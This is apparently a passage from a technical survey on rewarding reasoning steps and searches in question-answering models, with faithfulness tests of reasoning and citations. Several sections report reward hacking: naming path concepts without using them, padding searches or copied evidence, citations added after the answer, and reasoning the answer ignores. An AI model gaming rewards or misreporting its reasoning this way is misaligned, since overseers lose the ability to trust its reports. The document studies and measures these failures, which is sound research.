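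### Paying for a path through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, like those in 2WikiMultihopQA. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, used language models to extract such a graph from a single textbook. They then generated multiple-choice questions from paths through the graph, so each question came with its path without separate annotation. The model being trained has no search tool, so it must recall the facts. The reward checks whether its written reasoning mentions the concepts on the path.

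A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A right answer also earns a path bonus:

bonus = min((0.8 × coverage + 0.3 × [at least two concepts named]) × ρ, 0.8)

Coverage is the share of the path's concepts that the reasoning mentions. The term in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ρ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the bonus for repetitive text. The cap of 0.8 keeps the answer more important than the path.

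Wrong answers get no bonus, so a model can't earn partial credit by mentioning the right concepts on the way to a wrong conclusion. An earlier version of the reward from the same laboratory, in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026), gave 0.1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a path bonus of up to 1.5 in either case. A wrong answer could therefore score as high as 0.5, more than a right answer with no path bonus.

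The Namibia question has a path of three concepts: Namibia, Nujoma and Pohamba. If each name counts as one concept and there are no penalties for repetition or length, the two formulas give these rewards:

| Reasoning mentions | Answer | Bonus for any answer | Bonus for right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | right | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Namibia and Pohamba | right | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| none | right | 0.1 | 1.0 |
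| all three | wrong | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Namibia | wrong | −0.6 | −1.0 |

Under the earlier formula, a wrong answer that mentions the whole path earns a higher reward than a right answer that mentions none of it. The condition fixes that, but a model can still get the full bonus without mentioning Nujoma. Naming the country from the question and the man from the answer is enough, because two of the three concepts reach the cap. Stephen and Jha used reinforcement learning only on two-hop questions, whose paths all have three concepts.

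Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on longer questions, with three to five hops, from 78.1% to 87.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.5%. The gain was largest on five-hop questions, at 3.2 points. Stephen and Jha credit the path reward, but they didn't train a version rewarded only for its answers, so some or all of the overall 2.2-point gain may come from the answer reward.

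Fonseka and Jha (2026) report in *Repair Before Reinforce* that combining answer and path rewards gives larger and steadier gains if developers first correct the individual facts that a model still gets wrong.

### A model that scores each step

Gold documents and paths don't show whether the model interpreted what it found correctly. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trained a process reward model to judge each search and each piece of reasoning. A larger model, QwQ-32B, first labelled 109,664 steps from attempts at 2,000 HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, using the gold answer and a written rubric. The rubric counts a step as bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution. A search fails if it is vague, repeats a failed attempt or returns nothing relevant, and reasoning fails if it mixes up entities or makes a claim that the retrieved passages don't support.

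Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake in a maths solution. Kim and colleagues keep labelling after a mistake, because a model can recover from a bad search by making a better one.

They then let Qwen2.5-7B build a tree of possible continuations for each training question, and valued each step s like this:

V(s) = average value of what follows + 0.3 × step score

Each step scores 1 or 0. The average combines the F1 of the final answers with the scores of later steps, and both count for less as the path gets longer. When two continuations of the same text have clearly different values, the one with the higher value becomes the preferred example and the other the rejected one. Training raises the probability of preferred steps relative to rejected ones.

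In one example, a question is about the film director Vernon Sewell. A model not trained on the process reward model's scores finds John Sewell instead and answers about him. The process reward model marks that step as bad. The model trained on its scores keeps searching until it finds Vernon Sewell.

On five question sets, the trained model averaged 34.5% exact matches, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1 and 32.7% for a version that chose its preferred examples by the final answers alone. The 1.8-point gain over that version depends on the weight of the step score. A weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3 gave 31.4%, worse than using no step scores, while a weight of 1 gave 33.4%. Kim and colleagues compared these weights on the same question sets they used for their reported results, so the advantage of 0.3 may be partly due to chance.

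The change in flawed reasoning is clearer. When Kim and colleagues selected training examples by the final answer, 19.8% of the preferred examples reached a right answer despite a flawed step. Selecting by step scores cut this to 10.7%. After training, 40.3% of the right answers from the answer-only version followed at least one flawed step, compared with 26.8% for the version with step scores. The version with step scores also answered slightly more questions correctly, 474 compared with 447 out of 1,500.

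QwQ-32B both labeled the training data and judged the flaws afterwards, so a model that had learned to match its judgments would appear to have fewer flaws even if it had not improved. Given the same rubric, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with 91% of QwQ-32B's labels for answers and 77% for searches, but only 56% for pieces of reasoning. Some of the flaws are wasted searches rather than mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used two process reward models for other subjects, one of them maths, to pick the best of up to 128 attempts. The chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, because these models score reasoning on whether it is coherent, not on whether the documents support it. The model trained on search steps didn't have this problem.

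### Fact values from repeated attempts

If a fact turns up mostly in successful attempts, it is probably useful. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a way to reward facts on this basis, without any annotation beyond the gold answers. After a search, the model records what it has learned as short facts. Software groups facts with the same meaning and estimates the value of each group:

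V = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − success rate of all attempts

N is the number of attempts that recorded the fact, and S is how many of those succeeded. The added constants keep the estimate moderate when there is little evidence. For example, if only one attempt recorded a fact and that attempt succeeded, the fact's estimated success rate is 0.75 rather than 1.

Suppose four of eight attempts at the Namibia question succeed. Five attempts, including all four successful ones, record that Nujoma was the first president, so this fact has a value of 4.5/6 − 0.5 = 0.25. Two failed attempts record instead that Hage Geingob became president in 2015, which is true but doesn't help, and this fact has a value of 0.5/3 − 0.5 = −0.33.

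At each step, the method adds up the values of the facts recorded so far and maps the total to a number between −1 and 1. The reward is the change in this number. Recording the Nujoma fact first would earn a reward of 0.245, with 20% going to the search that found it and the rest to the step that recorded it.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained with this method on HotpotQA and the single-hop set Natural Questions, averaged 51.2% exact matches on seven question sets. The same system trained with only the final reward averaged 40.5%. The gap was wider on multi-hop questions, at 45.8% compared with 31.4%. But the system with only the final reward did worse than Search-R1, which scored 43.2%. Recording facts apparently made learning harder when it wasn't rewarded, so the 10.7-point gain partly reflects a weak baseline.

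The estimate also gives odd values when all attempts fail. The success rate is then 0, so every recorded fact gets a positive value, and the rarest facts get the highest. A fact that appears in only one of eight attempts gets 0.25, while one that appears in all eight gets 0.06. An annotated list of supporting facts would still separate useful facts from useless ones.

### Step values from branching attempts

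Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TREEPS-RAG*, estimate the value of a step directly from what happens after it. Instead of eight separate attempts, the model produces a tree in which several attempts share their first searches. The value V of a step is the share of the attempts below it that reach the right answer, and its credit is

A = (2 × V − V of the whole tree − V of the previous step) / √(number of attempts below it)

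The formula compares a step with the average for the question and with the position just before it. Suppose four of the eight attempts at the Namibia question succeed. Four attempts begin with a search for the *first* president, and three of these succeed. The other four begin with a search for the president, which mostly returns the current one, and only one of these succeeds.

- The search for the first president gets (2 × 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5) / √4 = 0.25.
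- The vaguer search gets (2 × 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5) / √4 = −0.25.
- A wrong answer given straight after the search for the first president gets (0 − 0.5 − 0.75) / √1 = −1.25.

In the attempt that fails after a good search, the search still gets a positive score and the final step is penalized, whereas an answer-only reward can't score the two separately.

A full tree would be far too large, so Zhang and colleagues keep only two searches at each branching point. They group searches by how many retrieved passages they share and keep one from each group, because differently worded queries that return the same passages add little. The model then generates about as much text as in Search-R1.

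In matched training on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using the tree with step values raised the average score over seven question sets from Search-R1's 47.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, and from 47.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B scored 46.7% with the tree but without the step values, so the step values added about 2.3 points. The gains for the older Qwen2.5 models are much larger, but they are measured against Search-R1 scores from other papers, where the training was different.

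Zhang and colleagues also had Search-R1 and the model trained with step values continue each other's failed attempts. The model trained with step values corrected more of them, so it seems to have become better at noticing missing evidence.

A tree gives a lucky guess about which document matters the same reward as a justified one, as do the sampled continuations that Zhao and colleagues used for science questions.

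### When annotated facts are worth having

The next table compares the gains. Scores are F1 for Huang and colleagues, multiple-choice accuracy for Stephen and Jha, and exact match for the others.

| Reward | Annotation besides answers | Model | Without | With | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold documents (Goel and colleagues) | documents for each question | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4 | 31.7 | other training settings changed too |
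| Covered sub-questions (Huang and colleagues) | sub-questions and passages | Qwen3-4B | 51.3 | 54.3 | question sets also guided development |
| Graph path (Stephen and Jha) | a path for each question | Qwen3-14B | 87.3 | 89.5 | baseline had no reinforcement learning |
| Step scores (Kim and colleagues) | model-written step labels | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7 | 34.5 | sensitive to the weight |
| Fact values | none | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 51.2 | baseline weaker than Search-R1 |
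| Branching attempts (Zhang and colleagues) | none | Qwen3-4B | 47.7 | 49.1 | baseline samples separate attempts |

We can't tell from the rows whether annotation helps, because scores from different papers aren't comparable. For example, StepSearch, which uses sub-question annotations from GPT-4o, gets 22.6% on MuSiQue in Zhang and colleagues' results and 13.8% in Kim and colleagues' results, both with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

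Huang and colleagues directly compared rewards for finding evidence. One needs no annotated facts and is given when the gold answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. Another gives credit for a fact only once the model has also retrieved the facts it depends on. In their example, the question is which dynasty the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A model finds that the king was Naratheinkha and that a king named Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Simple coverage gives credit for two of the three facts, while the stricter reward gives credit only for the first.

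The table shows F1 when the credit goes to the query that found the evidence.

| Reward besides the answer | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.3 | 53.7 | 24.9 |
| gold answer appears in retrieved text | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.2 |
| supporting facts found | 62.8 | 58.9 | 28.8 |
| supporting facts found, with those they depend on | 61.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 |

On HotpotQA, looking for the answer in the text worked as well as using annotated facts. Annotation did better on the other two datasets, but each score is based on 512 questions, so the 1.6-point difference on MuSiQue may be noise. Annotation may have helped most on 2WikiMultihopQA because its questions were also built from Wikidata relations.

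The stricter reward did worse than simple coverage on two of the three sets, although it seems suited to correcting disconnected reasoning. It delays credit for a fact until the model finds the missing link. For example, the search that finds Naratheinkha's father also gets credit for the dynasty, which an earlier search had found.

Annotation's advantage is clearest on questions that a model can't yet answer. If all eight branches end in wrong answers, every step has a value of zero, and the tree gives no more guidance than an answer-only reward. A list of gold documents still shows which searches came closest to finding the right evidence.

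### Searching for everything, and naming without using

Recall never falls when a model retrieves irrelevant documents, so a model can raise it by searching more. Goel and colleagues limit this by allowing at most five searches and five passages per search, but they don't penalize a model for using them all. Huang and colleagues' reward gives no credit for finding the same evidence again, but a useless search doesn't reduce the coverage either.

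*Harness-1* (2026) describes a system that must select at most 30 documents at the end, and includes precision in its reward. It uses a version of F1 that favours recall:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

For a question with two gold documents, returning exactly those two gets a score of 1, while returning 30 documents that include both gets 0.26, even though recall is perfect in each case.

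*SAAS* (2026) penalizes extra searches. It estimates the smallest number of searches that a question needs and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each one beyond that, but only if the answer is completely right. The penalty therefore doesn't push a model that is still failing to give up early. *QREF* (2026) rewards retrieving the entities needed at each step and penalizes queries that return empty or malformed results.

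Another option is to reward searches only when the answer also earns some reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adopts this rule because a model could otherwise collect rewards just by making more calls. However, an attempt with three good searches and a bad synthesis again earns nothing for its searches. This is less of a problem for Stephen and Jha, who use the same condition, because their model already answers most questions correctly before reinforcement learning begins. On MuSiQue, where most attempts fail, the condition would withhold the reward from most good searches. As a compromise, *SIGHT* (2026) has the model copy out the evidence it selects as relevant and gives a small reward of 0.2 if that evidence contains the gold answer, even if the model's own answer is wrong. A model could exploit this too, by copying out everything it retrieves.

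Models can game path rewards in a different way, by mentioning the right names without reasoning about them. Kansal and Jha require at least two concepts from the path and penalise repetition. They also dropped a reward for the apparent quality of the model's thinking, because it led to reward hacking. Stephen and Jha added a penalty for long responses, because a long enough response will mention some of the concepts by accident.

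None of these measures tests whether the model used the concepts. Stephen and Jha present one response as reasoning that follows the graph's path from local interneurons through the cerebellum to the control of voluntary movement. But the response mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum, and it chooses the right option mainly by ruling out the other three. The reward also ignores the relations between concepts, and one error Stephen and Jha found after training was that the model described a modulating effect as an inhibiting one.

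The method with fact values counts only distinct facts, so a model gains nothing by rephrasing one. It also gives no reward for a right answer if the model recorded no facts, but a model could satisfy this rule by recording any fact and then answering from memory.

*Search-G1* describes a reward aimed at this gap between finding and using evidence. It uses the model's internal representations to estimate whether the model needed to search and whether its answer relied on the retrieved text. Either estimate would be easy to exploit alone. Rewarding only reliance encourages the model to search for things it already knows, and a reward only for necessary searches doesn't depend on whether the model uses the results. The estimators also need updating during training because the model's representations change as it learns.

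## What step checks find in current models, and whether the steps produce the answer

A step check can find mistakes in the steps given for a correct answer, but it can't show whether the model used those steps to produce the answer. To test that, researchers change or remove part of the reasoning or evidence and see whether the answer changes.

### How often right answers follow flawed steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* finds flawed reasoning behind 50% of the correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55% of those from Llama-3-8B and 69% of those from Qwen-2.5-7B. The study covers 10,734 solutions to GSM8K maths problems, HotpotQA questions and school science questions. In its opening example, a model has to find 15% of 80 and writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but 12 is the right answer.

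Three language models graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and each step received the majority grade. A solution was "flawed" if the average grade of its steps was below 0.8. The table applies this rule to invented solutions that all reach the right answer.

| Solution | Average | Flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, one partly flawed | 0.75 | yes |
| Four steps, one wrong | 0.75 | yes |
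| Five steps, one wrong | 0.80 | no |
| Ten steps, two wrong ones that cancel out | 0.80 | no |
| Ten steps, three wrong ones that the model later discards | 0.70 | yes |

The rule is strict with short solutions and lenient with long ones. It would pass a solution containing the two cancelling errors from the school-water example if the solution also had eight sound steps. With a cut-off of 0.9, a single wrong step would fail any solution of up to nine steps, while with 0.7 it would fail only those of up to three. The study tried cut-offs in this range and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms.

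The grades are also uncertain. The judges were three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their agreement on a sample of 500 steps was 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but judges can agree on a wrong grade. A judge that wrongly failed one sound step in 20 would flag 19% of flawless four-step solutions. A majority vote reduces these false alarms only if the judges make different mistakes.

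Newer small models are still unreliable judges of reasoning steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave solutions with known errors to four such models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models identified the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Telling them the right answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The rate was highest on HotpotQA, at 68% on average, compared with 55% for maths and 51% for science. The models received the relevant text in only one of the study's four set-ups and otherwise relied on memory, so these solutions probably contain more invented details than those of a model that can look things up.

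A newer and stronger model had fewer serious flaws. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which solved 80% of the problems on the 2026 AIME. A panel of models found an average of 0.99 defects per correct solution and classed an average of 0.17 per solution as fatal, so at most 17% of the correct solutions contained a defect the panel considered fatal. Wrong solutions averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal.

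Kim and colleagues counted any right answer that followed at least one flawed step, and got 27% to 40% for their search models. The lower figure for Nemotron suggests that most of the flaws in the steps behind right answers are minor, at least in competition maths. It doesn't measure how much models have improved, because the studies differ in their models, tasks, judges and definitions.

### Good steps, lost values

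Models can also fail a problem even when they can do most of its steps. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 problems from university courses and split the instructors' solutions into sub-questions with answers. The best model in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 59.7% of the problems, and current models would probably do better.

Gao and colleagues took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and asked it one sub-question at a time, supplying the correct answers to the earlier ones. The model answered about 80% to 90% of the sub-questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the model struggles to derive correct intermediate results and carry them forward, and that the individual steps are not the main obstacle.

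That conclusion may be too strong. The unsolved text problems average 10.9 steps, so a success rate of 85% per step leaves about 1.6 failed steps per problem, and one can be enough to make the answer wrong. The failures could therefore come from one or two hard steps rather than from difficulty keeping track of many easy ones. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, since the solved problems are almost as long, averaging 10.6 steps.

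Giving the model the answer to one sub-question helped nearly as much as giving it a long series of sub-questions without answers. Hints with answers helped most in the middle of a solution. A correct value to continue from was evidently more useful to the model than a breakdown of the problem.

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the complete procedure for each problem, so the models didn't need to plan. For example, one five-step procedure takes the inputs 6 and 2, adds them to get 8, subtracts 2 to get 6, divides by 2 to get 3, multiplies by the earlier 8 to get 24, and subtracts the earlier 6 to get 18. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It was also 24 points lower when steps could use any of the last seven values than when they used only the most recent ones.

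Losing track of values explains only part of the 43-point drop in accuracy between the shortest and longest procedures. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by 25 points over the same range, which may account for much of the drop. Answers also had to match to three decimal places, a harsh standard for products that can have nearly 200 digits. Accuracy on multiplication and division was 35 points lower than on addition and subtraction.

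But models also skipped steps. For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies with the right number of written steps was 54 percentage points lower for the longest procedures than for the shortest. An executor recorded every true intermediate value, but the researchers checked only the final answers and the number of steps, so their results don't show where a calculation first went wrong.

One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, often gave its answer early without writing out any of the steps. Even when a model writes out the steps, those steps may not have produced the answer.

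### Programs produce their results, but not their comments

When an executor runs a program, the result follows from the operations by construction. This doesn't apply to everything in the program, as a faulty solution to the school-water question shows:

```
# water used by the average student
litres_per_day = 882 * 516
buildings = 2
answer = litres_per_day / 7
```

The result is 65,016, which is correct. Changing 882 would change the result, but deleting the line about buildings would not. A reader can work backwards from `answer` to find the lines that affect it. The comment is false, because 882 litres is the household figure, but it has no effect on the result. The wording of the sub-questions and facts in a Fermi program has no effect on the result either.

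The guarantee also covers only how the program produces the result, not how the model chose the program. It holds even for a program that just prints a memorised number.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

With reasoning in prose, no executor forces the answer to follow from the steps. To measure whether it does, Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short after each token and make the model answer at once. They call the resulting score the causal importance of reasoning:

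importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different.

Suppose the probability is 0.95 after the full reasoning. If it was already 0.95 at the start, the score is 0, because the reasoning didn't change it. If it was 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the second, the score is 0.31 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.22 with natural ones.

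A separate score measures whether an outsider could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have GPT-4o-mini work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. "Multiply 18 by 516, then by 7" would pass, while "multiply the daily use by the number of days" would probably fail. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with a step missing.

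Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and maths tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and the outsider score on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about 5 points better than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the reasoning model did 18 points better. The reasoning model thus seems to bypass its reasoning mainly on tasks where it doesn't need to reason. On a matrix transformation task, it learned to write a vague plan instead of the intermediate matrices, while its accuracy improved.

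Two changes to training can fix the problem. On eight tasks with scores near zero, fine-tuning on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4 and the outsider score to about 0.65. Adding either score to the reward also worked, without requiring those solutions or lowering accuracy. A model could inflate the outsider score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetitions.

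A low importance score for a whole solution doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because a single step may have settled the answer. If that step comes a tenth of the way through the text and the rest only checks the result, the probabilities in the example above would give a score of 0.06.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step raises the probability of the final answer. Few steps have a large effect, and those that do are hard to recognise. In one solution to a geometry problem, steps 220 and 305 express similar doubts about the work so far, but only step 305 has a large effect, raising the probability by 0.42. Models trained to find the important steps did reasonably well on wrong solutions but poorly on correct ones.

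### Changing a step and watching the answer

Another test is to alter a step and let the model continue. If we change 18 × 516 = 9,288 to 18 × 516 = 9,388 in the school-water solution, a model that relies on this step will answer 65,716. If it still answers 65,016, it may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error by repeating the multiplication.

Long solutions often repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes deleting single steps, replacing them with filler or paraphrasing them, and finds that a model can often recover the answer from the remaining steps even when the affected step is important.

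*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a test that replaces a step with text from a different problem. Replacing a class of steps that seemed to contribute nothing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing other steps lowered it by about 2 points. The difference supports the suspicion that the first group contributes nothing, but the second drop is also small, so replacing any one step leaves most answers unchanged.

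The result also depends on whether the altered text still contains the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished solution mostly follows a statement of the answer, such as "the answer is 65,016". Corrupting the calculation but leaving that statement would make the calculation look unimportant, even if the model needed it when writing the solution.

Because of such problems, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes the model's parameters rather than the text, in a way meant to disturb the computation behind one step. It then measures how this affects the model's confidence in its answer.

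A model's answer may not match its reasoning, even when the reasoning is sound. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models that reason their way to the right answer but give a different one when a user pushes back. These solutions would pass a check of their steps, so developers also need to check the answer.

### Wrong steps that lead nowhere

Reasoning models try out ideas, abandon them and correct themselves, so a mistake in the text may not affect the answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to such mistakes. They used language models to split 1,260 solutions and arguments from five models into small steps and link each step to the earlier ones it builds on. They also used language models to judge whether the reasoning in the maths and science solutions was valid.

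For the three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B), the wrong steps ended up as follows:

| What happened to the wrong step | Share |
|---|---|
| No link to a final answer | 79.6% |
| Linked to a correct final answer | 6.0% |
| Linked to a wrong final answer | 14.4% |

(The paper also says that 32.8% of the linked errors led to a correct answer, but 6.0 out of 20.4 is 29%.)

The model corrects many of its mistakes within a few steps. In one example, it adds up the mass of a chemical group as "16 + 13 = 31?", then writes "Wait" and replaces this with 16 + 29 = 45. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original step was valid in 64% of cases and the replacement in 84%. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the originals.

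Some false statements are deliberate. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that the solver expects to be false, and a search through several cases assumes each in turn. A grader who marks every false statement as an error would penalise both.

A raw count of errors can therefore rank solutions in the wrong order. In the table of invented solutions, the one with three discarded mistakes fails the 0.8 rule, while the one with two cancelling mistakes passes. To judge how the model reached its answer, an evaluator needs to know which errors the final argument relies on. Discarded errors can still matter for other purposes, such as training another model to imitate the whole text.

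The automatic linking of steps had an F1 of 0.65 on a manually annotated sample, and any link it missed could make a harmful error look harmless. The links also describe how the steps connect in the text, not what the model computed. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a test that hides one step from the model and measures the effect on later ones. The test predicted the links little better than choosing the nearest steps did. So 14.4% is the share of errors that lead to a wrong answer in the written argument, which may differ from the share that caused a wrong answer.

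### Citations added after the answer

A citation can also be correct without reflecting how the model got its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that says so. The output would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document. They call this post-rationalisation and estimate that it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

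Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated that experiment with newer models and a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model reads five passages and answers a question with citations. The researchers copy four words from its answer into a passage it didn't cite, and ask again. In one case, the model correctly says that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites that summary instead.

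The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B and three search models that other groups had trained from it with rewards for correct answers. The table shows how often, in percent, the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
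| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers didn't make the citations more faithful, though the test could only detect changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller effect is possible. The models couldn't run their own searches, so they all had the same evidence.

The control, a comparison with the unaltered text, matters because the model would cite some of the altered passages anyway. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited that passage again in 79% to 90% of cases. With the unaltered text the figure is 100% by definition, so the result is not strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

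The planted words show how easily a model's citation can be changed, but not where its answer came from. A model might also take "Heath Ledger plays the" as genuine evidence when the passage mentions the Joker. The rates therefore don't measure the share of citations that are unfaithful in ordinary use.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test more directly where the answer comes from. They take a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it in all the passages and ask the question again. A model that gives the new number used the passages, while one that repeats the old number relied on memory. Their first attempt left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read the year in "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured reliance on memory.

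When dates were changed by 18 to 40 years, the share of answers from memory rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same rate as for answers from the passages.

The rate also depends on how far the date moves:

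| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that normally follows its sources may reject one that puts a recent event in the wrong century, so the larger date changes probably cause some of the reliance on memory that they are used to measure. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the passage's date but added the one it remembered and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

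Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with a standard check of whether a passage supports a statement, but it did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the failure in this experiment. The edited passages no longer contained the remembered number, so a better checker should have detected the contradiction.

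Deleting a passage is a weaker test than changing a fact in it. If another passage contains the same fact, or the model has memorized it, the answer will stay the same whether or not the model used the deleted passage. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the effect of deleting single passages was only slightly better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) sort HotpotQA passages by whether the model cited them and whether removing them changed its output. In one example, seven uncited passages influenced the output and one cited passage had little influence. But their threshold is usually the median, so about half the passages count as influential however much removing them changes the output, and rewording the answer counts as a change. Testing ten passages takes 11 runs per question, and they did not do this for the full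 dataset. They compared citations with the gold supporting facts for all 7,405 questions. The citations had an F1 of 71.6%, but only 53.5% of the answers were correct, so the model often cited the right passages for answers that were scored as wrong.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't establish whether a citation is faithful, so it intervenes on the model's internal components. Changing a fact in a passage gives only indirect evidence, because the model may treat the altered passage differently from the original. A model can also know a fact and still answer from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims tested, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those 220.

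Datasets that annotate both facts and programs would make this test easy to extend to calculations. The supporting facts show which number to change, and the gold program gives the new correct answer. If the school's students use 20 litres a day instead of 18, the answer should rise from 65,016 to 72,240. A model that still answers 65,016 didn't use the new figure, even if it cites the right fact and writes out a sound calculation.

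## Step supervision against answer-only supervision: gains, costs and failures

A developer who already has the right answers must decide whether to also pay for step annotations. In the earliest comparison, the annotations improved the reasoning more than the answers.

### School maths in 2022

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter language model. For step supervision, they fine-tuned the model on written solutions. For answer-only supervision, they showed it five solved examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process.

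At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or one chosen with the help of a reward model. For each model, people then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
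| Written solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The answers were about equally good, but the model trained on written solutions made far fewer mistakes in the steps leading to them. The figures for flawed steps are noisy because the two raters often disagreed. The order of the top two rows is the same whether a step counts as flawed only when both raters reject it (7.9% and 4.8%) or when at least one does (31.7% and 18.0%).

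Answer labels took much less writing, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. Uesato and colleagues dropped about 20% of their human step labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. A cheaper method, which labelled steps by matching their intermediate numbers, gave 15.9% wrong answers, compared with 14.1% for the human labels.

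The reward model trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer was surprisingly good at judging steps. Its scores matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched labels for final-answer correctness only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models can recognise a sound step more easily than they can work out the final answer internally.

This let them improve the steps without step labels. When they selected training solutions with that reward model instead of the answer check, the share of the answer-only model's right answers that had flawed steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The best system in the study, which also learned from written solutions, reached 3.4%. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

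### 800,000 step labels

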